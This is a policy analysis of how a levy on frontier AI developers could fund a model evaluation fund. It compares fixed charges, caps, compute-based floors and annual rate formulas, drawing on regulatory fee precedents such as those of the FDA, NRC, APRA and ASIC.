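| Illustration ($ million) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part schedule | 62.0 | 35.0 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| With a fixed $2 million from each developer | 57.8 | 33.9 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
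| With a cap of 40% of the budget on any payer | 48.0 | 46.7 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| With a floor based on compute spending | 58.9 | 33.5 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 |

A fixed minimum charge for each payer covers the cost of keeping its file and staying ready to test its models. It also raises money from laboratories with no revenue. In the example, the five fixed charges raise $10 million, which reduces the revenue-based share to $70 million.

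New Zealand's central bank favours combining a fixed amount with a rate for a planned levy on the financial companies it supervises. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Prudential levy* (2026), a consultation paper, compares this option with a flat charge, size bands, and a single rate. A flat charge would cost each of 41 deposit-takers NZ$921,951, which the bank thinks would drive some out of the market. Size bands would make a company's bill jump when it moved into a higher band. The bank prefers to charge each locally incorporated deposit-taker NZ$50,000 plus about 0.0048% of its assets. Cabinet's final decisions are due in early 2027, according to the Reserve Bank's *Prudential Levy consultation* (2026) page.

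The bank also considered raising small bills to a minimum, as Australia does, but decided against it. If every developer's revenue share had to be at least $2 million, C and D would both owe exactly that, though C earns twice as much as D. Neither would owe more until its revenue passed about $2.4 billion. When a fixed amount is added to the revenue share instead, the bill rises with every dollar of revenue.

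Fixed amounts are hard on very small payers. A lender with NZ$10 million in assets would owe NZ$50,476 under the New Zealand proposal, compared with NZ$525 under the single rate. A $2 million charge would also create a small jump in what a developer owes when it reaches the $500 million revenue threshold. At a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, the developer would need $10 million of extra sales to cover the charge.

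**Caps.** The argument for a cap is that a fund which gets half its money from one company may hesitate to criticise it, and would be in serious trouble if the company refused to pay. In the example, a 40% cap limits A to $48 million. The other four companies share the $14 million above A's cap in proportion to their revenue, and B pays $11.7 million of it. B then owes almost as much as A on half of A's revenue, and the two still supply 79% of the budget.

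The Australian maximum has had a similar effect on mid-sized banks. COBA's *Proposed Financial Institutions Supervisory Levies for 2025-26* (2025), a submission from the trade association for customer-owned banks, describes the government's proposal for 2024–25. It would have raised bills by 30% for banks with assets of A$5 billion to A$100 billion and by 10% for a bank with A$1 trillion, because the budget grew while the maximum stayed the same. The government changed the figures after consultation and raised the maximum the next year. COBA's arithmetic is right, although its members would gain from removing the maximum because most are too small to reach it.

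The same thing would happen to an AI levy with a cap in dollars. If the budget rose by a quarter, from $120 million to $150 million, and A's cap stayed at $48 million, the others would pay 42% more. A cap set as a percentage of the budget avoids this but not the problem of mergers, which COBA also raises. If A and B merged, the new company would owe $48 million. C, D and E, with combined revenue of $6 billion, would owe the other $72 million, nearly three times what they paid before.

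With so few payers, a cap on any one developer's share seems a mistake unless public money covers the excess. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand rejected a maximum because the risks and benefits it charges for keep growing with size. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority charges larger deposit-takers a higher rate, according to the Reserve Bank's survey of other levies. A larger reserve and a rule that developers must pay the levy before disputing it can protect the fund from A.

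If legislators insist on a maximum, they should decide in advance how it grows. The Australian Treasury's draft *Payment Entities Supervisory Levy Imposition Bill 2026* (2026) would charge payment companies a two-part levy modelled on APRA's and let the minister set the minimum, maximum and rates each year. The maximum for the restricted part couldn't exceed A$10 million in the first year, and that ceiling would rise each year by inflation plus three percentage points. This would limit the minister's power without requiring Parliament to amend the law whenever costs rise.

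Comparing each developer's share of revenue with its share of compute spending shows the fund where to look for mistakes or avoidance. C has 2% of the five developers' revenue but 30% of their compute spending, so the fund should ask how C attributed its revenue. D has 1% of the revenue and 6% of the compute spending, but for the innocent reason that it is still building its business. The fund should therefore ask a developer about a mismatch before billing it on that basis.

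A stricter version sets a minimum. Suppose each developer's share of the $80 million must be at least a quarter of what it would owe if compute spending were the base. C would owe $24 million on that base, so its minimum share is $6 million, and its total bill rises from $7.7 million to $12 million. D's minimum share is $1.25 million. The other three are above their minimums and pay slightly less than before. Setting the minimum at a quarter is a political choice, and the fund would have to audit compute spending for at least the developers near their minimums.

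Some regulators already use two measures together. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand reports that Ireland's central bank charges Irish banks according to their shares of total assets and total risk exposure. The New Zealand bank didn't want risk measures in its own levy because they add complexity and exist for other purposes. A levy that charged developers more when evaluators found problems would be worse, since it would reward the fund for finding failures, just as hourly billing would reward evaluators for finding them.

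### The case for a single base

A single levy on revenue would be much easier to explain, and the amounts at stake are small for the largest payers. Moving to the two-part schedule changes A's bill by $13 million, or about 0.02% of its revenue. Each extra part adds definitions that lawyers can contest and another set of figures to check. The Australian government lists simplicity among its principles for such levies, according to ASFA (2026), the pension funds' association. ASFA still complains that the yearly consultation paper doesn't give enough detail about what the levies pay for.

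APRA uses a single base where one fits. Its 28 health insurers together pay about A$10 million a year according to the number of policies they hold, counting each joint policy twice, with no minimum or maximum. Auditors check the policy counts annually. APRA reasons that larger insurers tend to need more of its analysts' time, so the number of policies follows the cost of supervising them reasonably well.

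The New Zealand bank's approach to companies that run payment and settlement systems is even simpler. The four operators would each pay the same NZ$1.23 million, because they have no common measure of size and all matter to the whole financial system. That reasoning fits frontier developers less well, because their revenues are easy to compare, and in the example the largest is 60 times the smallest.

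Revenue fails the test that the policy count passes, because E has 3% of the revenue but 20% of the major releases. Switching to a two-part levy raises E's bill by $6.75 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, and D's by about $3.6 million, or 0.4%. These increases burden E and D more than the saving benefits A, so a legislature that wanted to favour smaller developers could reasonably choose revenue alone.

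The release fee is still worth including, because the fund would have to do most of the administrative work anyway. It must decide which models need a major evaluation whether or not it charges for them, and it must record what each evaluation costs to plan its budget. The $2 million charge adds only billing and some disputes. A floor based on compute spending would require a new set of audited figures, so it can wait until cloud providers have to report. If the rules for classifying releases aren't ready when the levy starts, a fixed $2 million from each developer plus a rate on revenue is a sensible first-year schedule. The fund should count releases and record staff time from the first day so that it can add the release fee later.

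## Adjust the rates each year so that proceeds match costs

The two-part schedule raises $120 million only if the fund has guessed next year's costs and revenue correctly. It will usually be wrong about both, so it has to calculate a new rate each year and correct for the last one. The core formula is:

**Rate = (budget − surplus carried over + planned addition to the reserve) ÷ forecast base**

A deficit counts as a negative surplus and raises the rate. The examples below use a single levy on revenue to keep the arithmetic short. Under the two-part schedule, the fund would first subtract expected release fees, then apply the formula to the rest.

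### Two years of the formula

In the first year, the fund needs $120 million, including $10 million for its reserve, and forecasts a base of $96 billion in developers' revenue, so the rate is 0.125%. If revenue turns out to be $150 billion, developers pay $187.5 million, which is $67.5 million more than the fund needs.

In the second year, the budget rises to $150 million and the fund forecasts a base of $200 billion. The reserve is already full, so the rate is:

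($150 million − $67.5 million + $0) ÷ $200 billion = 0.04125%

The rate falls by two-thirds only because of the surplus. Without it, the rate would have been 0.075%, and it will return to that level in the third year if the budget and the base stay the same. Developers would then see an 82% increase for no visible reason. If the fund returned the surplus in three yearly parts of $22.5 million each, the second-year rate would be about 0.064%.

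A lower rate can also return the money to the wrong companies. Suppose one developer paid 60% of the first year's levy but earns 30% of the second year's revenue. It contributed $40.5 million of the surplus but would get back half of that through the lower rate. The fund should instead credit each developer with the amount it overpaid.

Suppose that major evaluations rise from 20 to 30 in the second year. The extra ten cost $20 million, but the reserve holds only $10 million. At a steady pace of two and a half evaluations a month, the fund spends its budget for major evaluations by the end of August and empties the reserve by the end of October. It would then have to postpone the last five evaluations, borrow, or send developers a second bill.

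If it borrowed, it would need $190 million in the third year: $170 million for the heavier workload, $10 million to repay the loan and $10 million to refill the reserve. On a base of $250 billion, the rate would be 0.076%, which is 84% higher than the year before. The release fees in the two-part schedule would have prevented the shortage.

### How fast AI revenue moves

The levy base could plausibly come in 56% above its forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In August 2026, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put it above $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which relied on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion.

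A levy fund is unlikely to forecast a developer's sales better than the developer does, and developers can be far off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter (Clubic, *It surprised us*, 2026). Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

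All of these figures are run rates, which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by 12, so they are a poor substitute for a year's revenue. A company whose run rate climbed in a straight line from $20 billion in January to $80 billion in December would earn about $50 billion that year. The August and September figures for OpenAI also differ by about 75% despite being less than seven weeks apart, so they may not measure quite the same thing.

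The fund can avoid most of the forecasting problem by basing the levy on revenue from the last completed year, which it knows when it sets the rate. It would then bill each developer a fixed dollar amount and collect $120 million even if sales later changed. Ofcom uses the same method, but with a longer gap between the revenue year and the charging year.

The remaining error is in each developer's share. If developer A earned $60 billion of last year's $96 billion, it would owe $75 million. If it then earned only 40% of this year's revenue, its fair share would be $48 million. The fund could correct this after the year ended by refunding A $27 million and billing the other developers for that amount.

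### The US drug fee formula

The FDA recalculates its drug fees every year using a formula that Congress wrote into law. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out each step.

| Step | Amount for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434.4 million |
| Inflation, 5.03% | $72.2 million |
| Hiring and retaining specialists | $4.0 million |
| Capacity planning adjustment, for a heavier workload | $0 |
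| New positions that Congress agreed to fund in 2022 | $4.9 million |
| Operating reserve adjustment | $0 |
| Other costs of new initiatives | $40.6 million |
| **Total** | **$1,556.0 million** |

The FDA then set the 2026 application fee by dividing 20% of the total by the 66.469 full application fees it expected, and the program fee by dividing the other 80% by the 2,815 program fees it expected.

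The inflation figure is a weighted average of two rates. Pay and benefits per FDA employee rose by an average of 5.45% a year from 2022 to 2024, and consumer prices around Washington rose by 4.32%. Staff account for about 63% of the cost of drug reviews, so the adjustment is 5.45% × 0.63 + 4.32% × 0.37 = 5.03%. In 2025 the adjustment allowed for pay growth of 3.85%, which was close to the actual 4.07% growth in cost per employee in the drug programme, according to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*.

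An evaluation fund would need its own cost index. In the illustrative budget, about $63 million pays for people, $18 million for tokens and $39 million for everything else. If pay rose by 15%, token spending by 40% and everything else by 3%, the same evaluations would cost about $18 million more. A 3% adjustment for consumer prices would add only $3.6 million, leaving a shortfall larger than the $10 million reserve.

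The forecast of applications is a ten-year average, so it responds slowly to change. The FDA received the equivalent of 45 to 53 full fees a year from 2022 to 2024, well below the average of 66. It also discovered that when it set the 2023 and 2024 fees, it had wrongly left refunds out of its historical figures, which made past payments look higher than they were.

According to the FDA's plan, application fees for 2023 raised about $160 million, short of their $262 million share (20% of the target). Yearly program fees raised about $53 million more than their share, which offset about half of that shortfall and left the total within 4% of the target.

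### A workload adjustment that only goes up

The capacity planning adjustment is the closest existing model for a fund that faces an unpredictable number of model releases. The FDA calculates it in four steps:

1. Forecast the number of applications, meetings, safety reports and other tasks for the coming year.
2. Use staff time records to convert those tasks into the number of employees needed, and compare it with current staff.
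3. Ask managers whether the agency needs the extra money and could spend it during the year.
4. Convert the approved number of employees into dollars.

The third step has mattered most. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in 2022 that the FDA had overruled its formula all but once, because it couldn't realistically hire as many people as the formula called for. The adjustment added $23.9 million to the target in 2024, $1.5 million in 2025 and nothing in 2026. For 2026 the FDA forecast more new drug applications but judged that the fees it already expected could pay for any extra staff.

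The adjustment can't be negative, and each increase becomes part of the next year's base revenue. Drug makers asked for an adjustment that could also be negative when the FDA became more efficient. The FDA refused, according to minutes of a January meeting (FDA, 2026), because the extra money could shrink from year to year under an earlier agreement. Finance staff had therefore treated it as one-off funding and would not approve permanent hires. The FDA said it might accept a cap instead.

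Both sides have a point, and an evaluation fund could satisfy both by separating its costs. The budget for permanent staff could rise with workload but not fall until the next full review. The budget for outside specialists, human trials and tokens could rise or fall each year, since the fund buys these for each evaluation.

### The reserve and the hiring shortfall

The FDA must keep enough fee money in reserve to run its drug review programme for 10 to 14 weeks. It raises the fees if it expects the reserve to fall below that range and lowers them if it expects the reserve to exceed it. For 2026 the range was $291 million to $408 million. In June 2025 the FDA did not adjust the fees because it forecast a reserve of about $300 million for the end of that fiscal year, though the actual figure was $335 million.

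The surplus then grew because the FDA couldn't spend all its money. It had planned to hire 82 people for new initiatives in 2025 and hired 24. It expected to spend $1,386 million of fee money in 2026 while collecting $1,556 million. That would have left about $522 million in reserve, about $94 million above the 2027 limit. The FDA said it would expect to lower the 2027 fees if that happened, which probably helps explain why the 2027 rates fell although the base revenue rose.

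These corrections make fees rise and fall from year to year. The program fee rose by 9.5% in 2026, according to FDA, and fell by 5.7% in 2027. Fees in smaller programmes can change much more. RAPS reports that fees for factories making certain over-the-counter drugs rose by almost 150% in 2027, while that programme's base revenue rose by only 11.5%. Most of the increase must have come from other adjustments or from fewer expected payers.

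Drug makers want the FDA to hold less of their money in reserve. Under the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, the maximum reserve would fall from 14 weeks to 12 by 2030. The industry asked for the first cut to come a year earlier, in 2028, according to April minutes (FDA, 2026). The agency warned that fees could then drop sharply in 2028 and rise quickly over the next few years as it rehired staff. The FDA says it has also agreed that money set aside from the reserve will pay only for hiring and keeping drug review staff.

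A band of 10 to 14 weeks would be $23 million to $32 million on a budget of $120 million. That is probably about right for an evaluation fund, although for a different reason, which is the risk of a late payment. A owes $62 million under the two-part schedule, so a six-month delay would leave a gap of $31 million. This would be in addition to the $10 million for unscheduled evaluations. The FDA raised its minimum from eight weeks to ten over three years, and the fund could also build up gradually by adding about $10 million a year.

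### Conditions on public money

The FDA's fees depend on a minimum level of public spending on drug reviews. The minimum is the $148 million spent in 1997, adjusted for consumer prices, which came to $295 million for 2026 and $303 million for 2027. This keeps Congress from using the fees to replace its own funding. But when Congress doesn't provide enough to cover inflation and pay rises, the FDA may cut other work to reach the minimum.

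A fund that combines a levy with public money could use a milder condition. For example, if public funding fell 20% short, developers' bills could fall by 10%. A complete freeze would stop testing because of a decision that neither the fund nor the developers had made.

The law must also let the fund spend what it collects. Between 1998 and 2009 the FDA collected $78.9 million more in drug fees than Congress had specified in its yearly spending laws. It still holds the money and isn't sure it will ever be able to use it.

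### US nuclear fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain costs that the law excludes. Yearly fees cover whatever its hourly billing doesn't bring in. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the calculation.

| Step ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 944.1 | 971.5 |
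| Excluded costs | −137.1 | −152.6 |
| Expected hourly and other service fees | −205.4 | −188.2 |
| Adjustment for late and unpaid bills | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| **Yearly fees** | **603.4** | **630.6** |

The yearly fees rose by $27.2 million. The largest cause was a bigger budget, followed by a $17.2 million fall in expected service fees. Companies that pay yearly fees therefore cover the gap when others ask for less work.

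The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 mainly because it lost staff. To set the rate, the NRC adds up salaries and overheads, subtracts certain receipts, and divides by the hours its technical staff expect to spend on direct work. About 121 fewer employees were available for that work in 2026, mostly because of resignations, and each was expected to work slightly fewer direct hours. If an evaluation fund billed by the hour and developers hired away its testers, the price of an evaluation would rise for the same reason, and the wait would also get longer.

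Since August 2026, the NRC has also capped what it charges for certain reviews, following an executive order that called for fee limits to enforce deadlines. The agency must still recover nearly all of its remaining budget. Costs above a cap will therefore presumably move into the yearly fees, so companies that had no part in a review will help pay for it.

When reactors close, the remaining ones share the costs. Suppose 95 reactors each paid $5.26 million toward a total of $500 million. If five closed and total costs stayed the same, the others would each pay $5.56 million, or 5.6% more. That is far smaller than the increase when one of five developers leaves. The yearly fee for each operating reactor was $5.319 million in 2025, and the NRC proposed $5.553 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuke Fees for 2026*.

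For smaller groups, the NRC has used taxpayer money to cover some costs. Most operators of research reactors and similar facilities are exempt from yearly fees, so the few that pay could face very large bills. To keep those bills stable, the agency left $7.5 million of the group's costs out of the fees it charged in 2026, up from $1.3 million the year before. An evaluation fund could do this only if the legislature had agreed in advance to supply the money.

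### Australian levies set after the year ends

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, waits until it knows its costs before it sets its levies. For the year that ended in June 2026, ASIC published estimates in July. It planned to publish the final levies in December and send invoices between January and March 2027. According to Mondaq's *Your next ASIC invoice*, the Australian government sets ASIC's budget, so the agency can spend money long before the levies are paid.

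ASIC's estimates for the whole industry have been fairly accurate. ASIC reports that it expected to recover A$349.3 million for 2024–25 and recovered A$337.6 million. For 2025–26 it expects to recover A$400.5 million, 19% more than it recovered the year before, partly because it received more money for supervision and enforcement.

The bills for particular groups are much less steady, because ASIC divides its payers into 52 subsectors and charges each for its own costs. *ASIC confirms 2024-25 industry levy* (Dew, 2025) reports that ASIC first estimated the cost of regulating financial advisers at A$48.3 million for 2023–24, then lowered the estimate to A$45 million. The estimate for 2024–25 was A$39.2 million. *ASIC advisory levies rise materially* (SMS Magazine, 2026) reports that the expected levy per adviser rose 26% in July 2026, to A$3,037, on top of a minimum of A$1,500 per firm.

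Mortgage brokers and other credit intermediaries face a similar increase, from A$8.28 million to A$9.74 million. The Adviser's *ASIC levies surge for credit intermediaries* calls this "another sizeable jump". The *2025-26 CRIS summary of estimated costs and levies* (ASIC, 2026) attributes such changes to ASIC's yearly review of its priorities, which can shift work from one group to another.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also divides firms by type of business, into "fee blocks" that each carry part of its budget. This makes sense with tens of thousands of firms, because it keeps small advisers from paying for the supervision of investment banks. With five to ten developers, fee blocks would make bills erratic. If the fund charged a $10 million inquiry to a group of two developers, each would owe an extra $5 million. Spread over the whole industry by revenue, the same inquiry would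 cost D, the smallest earner in the earlier example, about $100,000.

### Billing in advance or in arrears

The FDA bills in advance. It published its 2027 rates on 30 July 2026, sent invoices for the yearly program fees on 18 August and required payment by 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year, according to the FDA. ASIC will invoice its payers at least 18 months after the start of the year being billed.

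Billing in arrears removes most forecasting errors, but someone has to lend the fund its budget. If an evaluation fund spent $10 million a month and billed six months after the year ended, it would spend $180 million before it received anything. A developer could also go bankrupt or leave the market in the meantime. Billing in advance would avoid these problems and let the fund sign contracts with evaluators before the year began.

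Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require advance payment and to specify beforehand how the fund refills its reserve, handles unused balances, pays refunds and deals with insolvency. The most practical arrangement is to send a provisional bill before the year starts, based on the last completed year's revenue, and correct it once the fund has audited accounts. The fund could add corrections to the next provisional bill and pay interest on refunds, to keep the corrections from becoming a second budget round.

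### Who approves the rate

A formula set in law can adjust fees quickly because nobody has to vote on them each year. The FDA applies its formula and publishes the new fees two months before the year begins. But Congress still has to renew the drug fees every five years. The laws behind all four of the FDA's fee programmes for human medical products lapse on the same day in 2027 (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026), so a delay in Congress would put all four at risk at once.

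The NRC needs a new budget from Congress every year. Its 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, but the president didn't sign its budget until 23 January 2026. The agency published its final fee rule in June, and the rule took effect on 17 August, about six weeks before the fiscal year ended. Setting the budget yearly gives elected officials more control over spending, but companies had to plan most of the year around proposed or old rates.

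For an evaluation fund, a mixture seems best, in which the law would contain the formula and a public body outside the fund would approve the budget each year, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. If approval came late, the fund would charge the previous year's total, adjusted for its own cost index. It could keep testing during a political dispute, but couldn't start expensive new work without approval.

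Changes to the legal thresholds need the same care, because they change who pays. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials who raised a threshold would have to wait at least 180 days before the change took effect. If the change took effect partway through a levy year, some developers would stop owing the levy after the fund had budgeted for their payments. A levy law should apply any new threshold from the start of the next levy year.

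### Limits on yearly change

Companies often ask for a limit on how quickly a rate can change. When the base is growing fast, limiting decreases as well as increases would be a mistake. If the law had limited changes in the rate to 25% a year in the two-year example, the second-year rate would have been about 0.094% instead of 0.04125%, and a base of $200 billion would have produced $187.5 million. After spending its $150 million budget, the fund would have held a surplus of $105 million.

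The limit should apply to the total the fund collects, excluding release fees, which rise only when developers release more models. If the total could rise by no more than 20% a year without special approval, the fund could go from $120 million to $144 million, but it would have to justify the last $6 million of a $150 million budget. Since 2019, US law has set a similar limit on reactor fees, tying them to their 2015 level plus inflation, but that limit applies only as far as practicable.

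Limiting how fast one developer's bill can rise would make its competitors pay the difference, as would capping its share of the budget. Letting the developer pay a large increase in instalments would solve any cash-flow problem without shifting the cost to competitors.

### Signs that the formula is failing

The fund should publish a few figures every quarter so that payers and legislators can see trouble before it becomes a deficit. Four kinds of trouble deserve attention:

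- **Growing surpluses.** One large surplus may come from a bad forecast of revenue. Two in a row suggest that the fund is budgeting for staff it can't hire, as the FDA did in 2025. The remedy is to remove vacant posts from the budget until the fund can fill them.
- **Testing backlogs.** The most useful measure is the number of weeks between a developer's notice of a new model and the start of testing. If the backlog and the surplus grow together, a higher rate won't help, because the fund already has money and lacks people. If the backlog grows while the reserve shrinks, the rate is too low.
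- **Mid-year supplements.** A second bill after a serious incident is reasonable. If the fund sends one every year, it is probably keeping its opening budget low to get it approved. The average supplement over the past three years should then go into the next budget.
- **Disputes over forecasts.** Some argument is healthy, and drug makers questioned the spending assumptions behind the FDA's reserve model in January 2026. It becomes a problem when forecasts keep missing in the same direction, or when payers can't see how the fund made them.

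Disputes are easier to settle when both sides can check the figures. The FDA built its reserve model as a spreadsheet that let both sides test different hiring and revenue scenarios. It has also proposed yearly technical meetings with published minutes and an outside evaluation of the drug fee programme, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Australian law requires ASIC to publish its actual costs for each group of payers, and ASIC also publishes how far those costs differed from its estimates. An evaluation fund could publish the same comparison for each major evaluation, which would show within a year or two whether $2 million is the right price.
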